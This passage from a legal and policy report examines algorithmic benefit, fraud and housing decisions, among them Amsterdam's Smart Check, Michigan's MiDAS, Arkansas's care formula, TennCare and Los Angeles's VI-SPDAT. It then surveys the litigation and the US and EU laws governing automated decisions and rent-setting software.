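De Zwart and the Participation Council believed that more testing could not have fixed Smart Check. In de Zwart's view, correcting a model for one group leaves other groups unprotected, and a city should not judge people by predictions based on past behavior. Amnesty International also opposes public bodies using AI for this kind of decision. These critics have some mathematical support, because a city that satisfies one fairness measure usually has to accept a gap between groups on another.

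But much of this argument applies to caseworkers too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Amsterdam had promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. Random checks, as in Rotterdam, avoid biased selection by design, but most of the people checked have done nothing wrong, and the checks do not help a city decide which new applications need a closer look.

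On a more favorable reading, the pilot served its purpose. Amsterdam decided what it would measure, found that the model failed and stopped after one summer, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for about four years. Amsterdam also learned something about its caseworkers that it might otherwise never have measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, thinks that finding a fair system takes trial and error and that a city has to accept the cost.

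Much of that burden fell on welfare applicants, whose representatives had asked the city not to run the pilot. A safer option was to repeat the city's earlier test on new applications, with no consequences for the applicants and with caseworkers screening the same files. That would probably have revealed the change in the bias and provided the comparison that the pilot lacked. The limited pilot was better than a quiet launch, but it could have been more careful.

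Both readings leave open whether a model with balanced error rates would be lawful. Government bodies have produced several guides to fair algorithms, but TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) found that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far statistical fairness measures match the legal test for discrimination.

De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amsterdam has since introduced a tool with a somewhat similar purpose. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, staff have used it since July 2025 to help identify which requests for local tax relief qualify, and a staff member makes the final decision. An error might delay someone's tax relief, but it would not lead to a fraud investigator visiting their home.

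## Benefit and housing-priority decisions in Michigan, Arkansas and Los Angeles

In Rotterdam and Amsterdam, an official still decided what happened to anyone the model flagged. Michigan's unemployment agency automated that decision, the penalty and the collection of the money. Arkansas used a formula to set disabled people's hours of home care, and Los Angeles used a questionnaire to rank homeless people for housing. States, not cities, ran the Michigan and Arkansas systems, but lawsuits against state agencies have produced much of the US law on automated benefits.

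### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency needed money when it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession, and that the state's auditor had found it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

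Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in a December 2020 ruling, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had reported. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who used the agency's website had ten days to answer, and those who used paper mail had fourteen. If no answer arrived, the program recorded that the claimant had lied on purpose. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. Fraud differs from a mistake only in intent, and Lawson noted that MiDAS was not programmed to determine intent.

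The program then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, plus a list of what the claimant owed. The claimant had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment with interest. The state then took the claimant's tax refunds and, if those did not cover the debt, part of their wages.

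Sometimes the agency's own arithmetic created the mismatch. When neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable weekly figures, the agency divided the earnings evenly across the period, a practice known as income spreading. Suppose a woman earns $3,600 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims $300 a week for the other seven. Spreading her pay over the quarter gives about $277 a week, so the agency's records show earnings in seven weeks when she truthfully reported none. If the agency demands back all seven payments, she owes $2,100, plus a fourfold penalty of $8,400.

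The agency billed Patti Jo Cahoo $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. It posted her questionnaire online in May 2014, almost a year after her benefits had ended, when she had little reason to check her account. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire went to an address she had left, and the state collected almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. Her file shows the program moving her case from one stage to the next within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

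### How often the findings were wrong

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A month later, a US Labor Department official warned the agency's director that an automated system is not allowed to make such findings. The state then reviewed its old cases in stages.

| State review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First results, late 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
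| Later cases, as of May 2017 | Part of a group of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| Completed review, August 2017 | More than 62,000 | 43,928 (about 70%) |

The first figures come from the Associated Press (2017), and the May figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). WKAR (2017), a Michigan public broadcaster, reported that the review was complete. The exact number of reversals comes from *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, published by the Small Business Association of Michigan (SBAM).

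About 70% is a better estimate of MiDAS's overall error rate than the 93% given in many accounts, including Carr's. The 93% figure covers fewer than half of the 53,633 cases that the system flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The later reviews included cases in which staff had played some part, and nearly half of the findings checked by May 2017 were still wrong. Lawson's description suggests this was because staff applied the same rules as the program when they made the decision themselves, so an unanswered questionnaire still counted as fraud.

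A reversal means that the agency could not support an accusation for which it had already penalized the claimant, though a claimant like Mendyk could still have received too much by mistake. The agency refunded $20.8 million. Its penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM, which links the growth partly to MiDAS.

Refunds could not undo all the harm. Carr describes people who lost homes, went bankrupt and still fail credit checks. Cahoo found the full amount of her debt on her credit report, where a landlord's screening company could also have seen it.

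### The claim against the state

In early 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collections and review the automated findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches. Neither step compensated people for the harm the seizures had caused.

Grant Bauserman sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in state court in 2015. The agency had billed him $19,910, and he protested on time, but it took his tax refund that June before the protest was resolved. In September it declared its own findings "null and void" and returned the money.

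In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency argued that Bauserman could not claim damages because unemployment law already gave him a way to appeal, but four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices disagreed. They held that people can claim money from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts weigh several factors, and concluded that it did not support damages in this case. The ruling matters because states are largely immune from damages in federal court, but it rests on Michigan's constitution and does not bind other states.

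A deadline excluded most of the victims. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) explains that the class could include only people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015. People whose wages the state began taking in 2014 had waited too long to sue, although many of them may not have known why they were losing money. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported that a judge approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024. About 3,000 people qualified, for an average of less than $7,000 each.

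According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025), another, later settlement of $55 million covers more than 23,000 workers who said the agency had demanded repayment of pandemic benefits before deciding whether they had appealed in time. Their claims did not depend on MiDAS's fraud rules, but they suggest that turning off one feature in 2015 did not stop the agency from collecting money before resolving disputes.

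### Officials and contractors in *Cahoo*

Cahoo and other claimants sued agency staff and private contractors in federal court under Section 1983, which lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting for a state. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, let their due process claim proceed. It reasoned that any reasonable official would have known not to take benefits and property without notice and a hearing, whether or not the process was automated.

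By 2023, Lawson had refused to let the plaintiffs represent a class, and the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had all stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them of fraud. In the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), two of the three judges gave the two remaining agency supervisors qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. The majority accepted that *Goldberg v. Kelly* clearly covers cutting off current payments, but found no precedent that prohibited giving someone a fraud notice and a right to appeal, then seizing money months or years later.

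The majority did not decide whether MiDAS's forms were constitutional. They called the program "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and said it made no sense to let a computer judge a claimant's intent, but they would have ruled the same way if staff had done every step by hand. Judge Alice Batchelder, dissenting, argued that the harm occurred when the agency declared the claimants guilty and imposed the penalty, and that a jury should hear the evidence. Her view fits what happened to Cahoo better, because the notice created a debt about five times the size of the benefits in dispute. Under the majority's approach, a state risks more by stopping a small weekly payment than by fining someone heavily after the payments have ended.

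The contractors had less protection because private companies do not get qualified immunity. FAST Enterprises, a software company, configured MiDAS from a product it already sold. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency and managed the project. Both argued that the agency had made every decision.

In a 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that a jury could hold both companies responsible. CSG had advised the agency to spread income and to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. The agency also relied on CSG's expertise to write its request for bids, which required a system that could decide cases "without staff intervention". In CSG's favor, it had also recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions and that the questionnaire explain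 the accusation more clearly, but the agency ignored both suggestions.

As Lawson acknowledged, FAST had a better defense because the agency wrote the decision rules and FAST coded them. But FAST had agreed to develop the letter templates and told the agency that its system would comply with the law. FAST could not claim to have relied in good faith on the law at the time, because Michigan already required agency representatives to examine claims.

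Lawson applied a looser test of proximate cause than the one that protected CoreLogic in the CrimSAFE case. Under the Sixth Circuit's Section 1983 decisions, a company can be liable for a state agency's later actions if the company could have foreseen them, but foreseeability is not enough under the FHA. A company that builds a filter to a client's specification may therefore be easier to sue if the client is a government.

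No jury tested that idea, because the four plaintiffs settled with both companies for a total of $180,000 (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*) and dropped the suit in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). FAST's lawyers said the plaintiffs had conceded that FAST was not responsible for the harm. The settlement averaged $45,000 per plaintiff, a good result for them but a small cost for companies that win statewide contracts. Michigan hired another contractor, Deloitte, to build a replacement for MiDAS.

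### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for attendants who help low-income disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgment to recommend weekly hours of care. Then the state's Department of Human Services brought in a formula, the Resource Utilization Groups system. A nurse still asked many questions about the person's health and abilities, but a computer program used some of the answers to place the person in one of a fixed set of groups, each with its own number of hours. The nurse could no longer add hours for needs that the groups did not reflect.

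Recipients who sued said the change cut their hours of care by an average of 43%, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut that size would take someone from 40 hours a week to about 23, or a little over three hours a day. A person who cannot get out of bed alone may then have no one there at some mealtimes. The 43% covers only people who sued, so it probably overstates the average change for everyone in the program.

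The lawsuits also exposed coding errors. The program mishandled cerebral palsy, which plaintiff Bradley Ledgerwood has, and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Recipients could not have found these errors from their notices, which gave the new number of hours but not how the program had calculated it.

Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, challenged those notices in federal court. In 2016 Judge D.P. Marshall Jr. ruled in their favor on due process grounds, because people cannot contest a cut without knowing the reason for it. The ruling let the state keep the formula if it explained the results. In 2022 the federal appeals court for Arkansas denied state officials qualified immunity in *Elder v. Gillespie*, a case about the same kind of notice. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, the Arkansas recipients were still receiving care when the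 state moved to cut it, so *Goldberg* clearly applied.

The state courts stopped the formula itself, for a different reason. Arkansas law requires agencies to announce a new rule and let the public comment before it takes effect. Ledgerwood and others argued that the department had not done this properly, and in 2017 the state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the formula. Judge Wendell Griffen later barred the department from using it until it had adopted the rule correctly. The department responded with an emergency rule that kept the formula in use, and Griffen held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt-of-court order* reported that the Supreme Court reversed that finding by five votes to two because the emergency rule complied with Griffen's order.

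The recipients had won on procedural grounds, so the department could comply with the ruling by publishing the same formula. Public comment would still have been useful, because doctors and disabled people might have noticed that the groups did not suit some conditions. But it would have been less likely to reveal the coding error that lawyers found by questioning experts and examining how the program handled particular cases. Arkansas replaced the formula in 2019.

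### Tennessee's Medicaid software

A more recent ruling concerns TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance to about 1.5 million people with low incomes. In 2019 the state launched an eligibility system that Deloitte operated. The project cost about $400 million, according to Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands*. The software was supposed to collect a household's information once and check it against every type of coverage its members might qualify for. For example, a mother might lose coverage as a parent when her child turns 18 but still qualify because of a disability.

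On August 26, 2024, Judge Waverly Crenshaw found that the state had broken federal Medicaid law and the Constitution. The system had ended people's coverage without considering all the categories under which they might qualify. The Network for Public Health Law lists other violations, including sending misleading notices or none at all and denying people the chance to contest a decision. In one case the state sent a family's paperwork to a horse pasture.

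TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, blamed inaccurate data, mistakes by workers or "some other systems defect". Crenshaw treated the software's errors as TennCare's own, according to *Case Explainer* (Grusin and Edwards, 2024), which was written by staff of one of the groups that represented the plaintiffs. The National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court* says the judge called the state's response to known problems "lethargic". TennCare had also performed badly before the software. In 2019 reporters found that a process built around mailed paper forms had removed at least 220,000 children from the program or put them at risk of removal. The case is therefore weak evidence that automation made TennCare worse, but strong evidence that a state cannot defend an unlawful decision by blaming its software.

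The plaintiffs avoided the qualified immunity defense that defeated Cahoo's claim against the Michigan supervisors, because it protects officials only from damages and they sought a court order to restore their coverage and fix the process. They sued Smith but not Deloitte, so the ruling does not address the contractor's liability. They kept their class action together, which let them show that errors recurred across thousands of cases. After the ruling, Crenshaw postponed a decision on the order while the two sides entered mediation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules*.

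### Ranking homeless people in Los Angeles

Los Angeles has far more homeless people than subsidized apartments with support services, so its Homeless Services Authority has to choose among people who all qualify. HUD required local agencies to use a standard assessment that could identify the most severe cases. Many chose a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). In a 2015 report, HUD named it as one way to meet the requirement but warned that the evidence for such tools was limited, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023).

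An outreach or shelter worker asks, for example, whether the person owes anyone money or has recently taken an ambulance. Answers that indicate more danger add points, up to 17. Until the authority changed its approach, the people with the highest scores had priority for housing. Nobody told them that the interview produced a score, according to The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing*.

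The Markup, a US newsroom that investigates technology, obtained more than 130,000 of these surveys going back to 2016. It found that the system had for years rated Black people as less vulnerable than white people, which lowered their priority for permanent housing. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) reports that Latino people also received lower scores. Black residents made up 7.6% of the county's population but almost a third of its homeless people.

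A gap in scores does not by itself prove that the questionnaire is wrong, just as flag rates alone could not settle the question in Rotterdam. White people on the street might have been in worse health on average. But the tool measures only what people are willing to tell a stranger. Someone who fears the police or losing her children may answer "no" to questions about drugs or violence, especially if she does not know that a frank answer could help her get a home. Groups with more reason to distrust officials would then get lower scores even when their needs were the same. The authority might reasonably fear that people would exaggerate if they knew about the score, but secrecy favors people whose caseworkers explain the system to them.

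Researchers at two local universities had been studying the problem alongside the authority since 2020 to improve the tool and make it fairer to Black people, according to the USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023). An article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC says they also found the questionnaire biased toward white people and ineffective overall. The finding that it was ineffective is more damaging than the gap in scores, because it undermines the reason for asking such intrusive questions.

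City Council member Nithya Raman introduced a motion for reform soon after the first investigation. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reported that by February 2024 the authority was taking steps to make its approach fairer. The authority still used the 17-point scale but gave the score less weight, and anyone with at least eight points could receive priority, depending on other factors. A person with nine points no longer automatically ranks below a person with twelve, but the change does not help someone who scores seven because she did not disclose an assault.

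### Whether a place in a queue counts as property

The Michigan, Arkansas and Tennessee plaintiffs could all rely on due process because the law guarantees the benefits at issue to everyone who meets the conditions. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that due process protects a benefit only if the person has a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, not just a need or desire for it. No law guarantees an apartment to every homeless person in Los Angeles who scores eight on the housing-priority assessment.

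Due process can protect people applying for benefits as well as those already receiving them. In the Sixth Circuit's *Wilson v. Gordon* (2016), people still waiting for a decision on their applications to TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, won an order entitling them to hearings. Federal rules give the state 45 days to decide most Medicaid applications and 90 days for those based on disability. Because everyone who qualifies must receive coverage, an applicant who meets the conditions already has an interest that due process can protect.

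Courts disagree more about housing, where the supply can run out. In *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968), applicants for public housing said the authority did not process their applications in any reasonable order. The Second Circuit held that due process requires "ascertainable standards" for choosing tenants, and a lottery or a chronological list where applicants are equally qualified. *Holmes* predates *Roth*, so its reasoning is somewhat vulnerable. But in *Ressler v. Pierce* (1982), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that an applicant for federally subsidized housing had enough of an interest to require some procedural protection. Two years later, the Seventh Circuit rejected a similar claim in *Eidson v. Pierce* because private owners could choose among eligible applicants.

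A homeless person in Los Angeles could therefore use *Ressler* to argue for an explanation of her score and a chance to correct it. The authority would reply that *Ressler* concerned a particular federal subsidy, while its own ranking only helps it decide whom to refer to an apartment. *Holmes* might not help her much, since even a poor numerical score is a standard. She would have a strong complaint about the secrecy of the scoring but a much weaker one about its questions.

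Discrimination law fits her case better because it does not require an entitlement. A disparate-impact claim under the FHA would begin with data like The Markup's. The authority would then have to justify the questionnaire, which would be difficult given the finding that it was ineffective. But HUD had named the VI-SPDAT as an acceptable tool, which would help the authority show a legitimate reason for adopting it. The plaintiff would also need to prove that the scores, rather than a shortage of apartments or the other factors staff considered, had kept Black people out of housing.

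A remedy would be harder to design in Los Angeles than in the benefit cases. Michigan could refund Bauserman's money and Arkansas could restore Ledgerwood's hours without taking anything from another claimant. If a court moved one person up the Los Angeles housing list, someone else would wait longer unless the city found more apartments.

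## State, city and European laws on automated decisions

The people harmed by Michigan's and Arkansas's systems had to rely on constitutional and general administrative law, because no statute addressed the software. Since 2024, several states, about a dozen US cities and the EU have passed laws aimed at automated decisions. The laws differ in whom they cover, what a company or agency must do before using a system, what affected people are entitled to and who can enforce the rules. The laws on rent-setting software are the simplest, since most ban a type of product and let tenants sue.

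### Bans on rent-setting software

San Francisco's ban, in effect since October 2024, forbids landlords to use software that processes competitors' nonpublic data to advise on rent or occupancy. By August 2026 thirteen more cities and counties had passed bans, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). Minneapolis also limits its ban to nonpublic data, and Philadelphia appears to do the same. Landlords in these cities may still use software that reads only advertised rents.

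New York's law, set out in New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), is broader and applies to any software that performs a "coordinating function". Software does this if it collects data on rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate owners or managers, processes that data (including by training an algorithm on it), and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law exempts software that calculates limits for rent-regulated or affordable housing.

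The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents from such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, even if no landlords agreed on anything. Foley's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) points out that the definition does not distinguish public from confidential data. A landlord might also break the law by starting from the recommended rent and adjusting it. That would cover the manager in the earlier example who rejected a recommendation but still charged more because of it.

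If the program used by Alder Court and Birch Court relied on their advertisements instead of their leases, San Francisco's ban would no longer apply, but New York's probably would. The owners could argue against this by saying that a program reading a public website does not collect data "from" a landlord. But one of the New York law's sponsors suggested that it might cover even a small landlord who asks ChatGPT to analyze rents found online.

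California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, amended the state's general antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, and applies to every industry. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, it defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The data need not be confidential. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or if someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price.

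| Law | In effect since | Competitor data that count | Must a tenant prove an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | October 2024 | Nonpublic | No |
| Philadelphia | February 2025 | Apparently nonpublic | No |
| New York State | December 2025, now partly blocked | Public or nonpublic | No, in a claim against a landlord |
| California | January 2026 | Public or nonpublic | Yes, unless there was coercion |
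| Berkeley | January 2026 | Nonpublic and less than 90 days old | No |
| Minneapolis | March 2026 | Nonpublic | No |

Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* concludes that AB 325 may not forbid much that was previously legal, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) described an earlier version as a clarification. The law's procedural change may be more useful. According to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the defendants. Tenants often cannot get such facts until a judge lets the case proceed and landlords must hand over documents. The change probably helps less in federal court, which applies its own rules on what a complaint must contain.

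The local bans let tenants claim fixed sums without an economist's estimate of how much they overpaid. In San Francisco the penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, and each month for each apartment can count as a separate violation. A landlord who used a banned program in a 100-unit building for a year could face penalties of up to $1.2 million. Greystar paid nine states less than $9 for each unit it manages. Philadelphia tenants can choose between $2,000 per violation and three times their actual loss. Foley puts New York's civil penalties at up to $1 million, and tenants there may be able to sue for triple damages.

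In July and August 2026, tenants in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia sued large landlords under these laws. Providence brought a case in municipal court over a building called 95 Lofts. Many of the complaints reuse evidence from the RealPage litigation, but the plaintiffs have to show that a building used the banned feature after the local law took effect. Vendors were removing competitors' nonpublic data from their products during the same period, so Morgan Lewis expects the date of each change to be crucial. A landlord may have broken the law for only a few months.

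### RealPage's free-speech suits

RealPage argues that a recommended rent is speech, so a ban on recommendations violates the First Amendment. It sued Berkeley first, in April 2025, a few weeks after the city council passed a ban. Its complaint distinguished the recommendations from commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less, according to the Open Markets Institute's *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley declined to block the ordinance immediately and wanted more information about the product, according to Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley's AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025).

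Berkeley nonetheless suspended its ban to limit legal costs and began talks with the company. *Amendments to Ordinance Prohibiting the Sale or Use of Coordinated Pricing Algorithms* (Brown, 2025), a memo from the city attorney, describes the resulting changes, which the attorney expected to end the lawsuit. The original ban covered both public and nonpublic data from competitors. The revised ban covers only nonpublic data less than 90 days old, and it lets vendors train their models on any data as long as the program does not use those data when it calculates a recommendation. The revision also deletes a finding that the software had contributed to double-digit rent increases. RealPage dropped the suit for good in January 2026.

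Berkeley's revised ordinance is weaker than the federal consent decree, which requires training data to be at least a year old. It therefore adds little for tenants whose landlords use RealPage, except a right to sue. It matters more for other vendors, which the decree does not bind.

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in November 2025. James replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not speech, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026). Antitrust law has always punished some communication, since competitors can hardly fix prices without it. RealPage argues that a ban this wide also stops lawful advice based on public information.

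On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision on landlords. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them. A state may restrict commercial speech if the restriction reasonably fits an important goal, and Caproni thought New York would probably fail that test. She called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that RealPage was only "marginally" likely to win. James has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request.

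The order covers only part of the law, and the separate rule against vendors who help landlords avoid competing appears to remain in force. The order restrains the attorney general, not tenants, so a tenant could perhaps still sue a landlord, although the landlord would raise the same constitutional defense. If other judges adopt Caproni's reasoning, the city bans have a better chance of surviving than New York's, because they leave a vendor free to give advice based on public data. As a result, though, they do not stop landlords from coordinating through shared rules.

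### Laws on high-stakes decisions

Tenant screening and benefit decisions fall under a different group of laws, which mostly regulate how an organization uses a system instead of banning it.

| Law | Who is covered | Duties before use | What the affected person gets | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Developers and users of "high-risk" AI | Reasonable care against discrimination, yearly impact assessments | Notice, correction, appeal | Attorney general |
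| Colorado, 2026 | Developers and users of tools that materially influence major decisions | Notice and documentation | Explanation, data used, human review | Attorney general |
| New Jersey, 2025 | Landlords, employers, lenders and others | None specific to software | A claim over unjustified effects | State agency, individuals |
| California privacy rules | Larger businesses whose tools replace human judgment | Risk assessment and notice | Opt-out or human appeal, explanation | Privacy agency, attorney general |
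| EU AI Act | Developers and users of listed high-risk AI | Testing, oversight, sometimes a rights assessment | Explanation | National authorities |
| EU data protection law | Any organization deciding solely by automated means | A legal basis | Human review, explanation, a way to contest | Regulators, individuals |

### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions, including those about housing. The law required companies that built or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the systems every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. In 2025 they could not agree on changes and only postponed its start from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

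On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI act. He signed it weeks before the 2024 act's postponed start date, so that act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and sets penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

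Colorado's new law gives rejected applicants more rights than the FCRA does. Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement* describes a notice that explains the decision, a way to learn what inputs and data the tool used, and a chance for "meaningful human review". Mary Louis's landlord refused all appeals, which a Colorado landlord would find hard to do under this law. The law also applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, so a leasing agent's final approval does not by itself exempt the landlord.

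Explanations and appeals help one applicant at a time. The yearly assessments would have made companies look for patterns across all applicants, which a rejected renter cannot see. Without them, a company could handle every appeal and still use a score that leads it to reject Black applicants far more often than white ones. The company might still be breaking fair housing law, but someone else would have to find the disparity.

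As of early December 2026, Colorado's replacement law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Enforcement may start later, because xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, has challenged Colorado's law in court. According to LawFuel, a legal news site, a court order stops the state from enforcing either the original law or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules to make that request. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so nobody could enforce it in the meantime.

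### New Jersey and California

In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted binding regulations on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. They apply to automated tools as well as ordinary policies, and the state would still have its own written test for disparate impact if HUD deleted the federal one. New Jersey did not join the fourteen states that issued guidance in September 2026.

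The New Jersey law also protects people who pay rent from a lawful source such as a voucher, and it forbids aiding discrimination. A renter with Louis's record could therefore challenge both the landlord and the vendor in New Jersey, as Louis did in Massachusetts. The rules do not require anyone to test a score before selling it, so they depend on renters and officials to find the harm afterward.

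By contrast, California's privacy agency imposes duties that start before a decision is made. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 1, 2027 to meet the main requirements for existing tools. A covered business must tell people before it uses such a tool for a significant decision, including one about housing. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can change the result, and explain on request how the tool reached its output.

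The rules apply only if the tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A human reviewer counts only if that person understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. By that definition, the manager who turned Mikhail Arroyo away would not have counted, because she could not see his record. It is less clear whether a manager who skims the file and could overrule the program would count. Companies have a reason to hire such a manager, because the rules might then not apply to them.

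The underlying privacy statute creates a wider gap by exempting much of the information that the FCRA already regulates. Ordinary tenant screening reports may therefore fall outside the rules, even though they list housing decisions. The statute also applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it does not cover welfare offices, housing authorities or many small landlords. Individuals cannot sue over violations of these rules.

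### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers public bodies directly. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's preamble mentions housing assistance among these benefits. Systems on the list can be exempt from the strict rules if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which rated applicants based on their personal circumstances, would probably be high-risk even though officials made the final decision.

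The developer of a high-risk system must check its training data for bias and make sure they are sufficiently representative. Rotterdam would have had trouble meeting this requirement because its training data included far too few young people. Developers must also design the system so that people can oversee it. A city that builds its own model has the duties of both a developer and a user.

Before first using a system, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The body must then notify the national regulator of the results. This duty would make it harder to launch a system without considering these questions, but it does not require the body to publish the full assessment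 or measure error rates. Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot failed even though the city had obtained several favorable reviews of the system.

The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, but no right to damages. National authorities enforce the Act, and each country decides whether they can fine public bodies.

Most of this is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. As originally adopted, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which could help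 cities run the tests Rotterdam skipped.

It is unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering chapter III, sections 1 to 3, while the right is in chapter IX, so on that reading it has applied since August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, which are defined in the postponed part, so a public body could argue that it has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

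### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Europeans can already use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law, but with safeguards such as human review. The article covers simple programs as well as AI.

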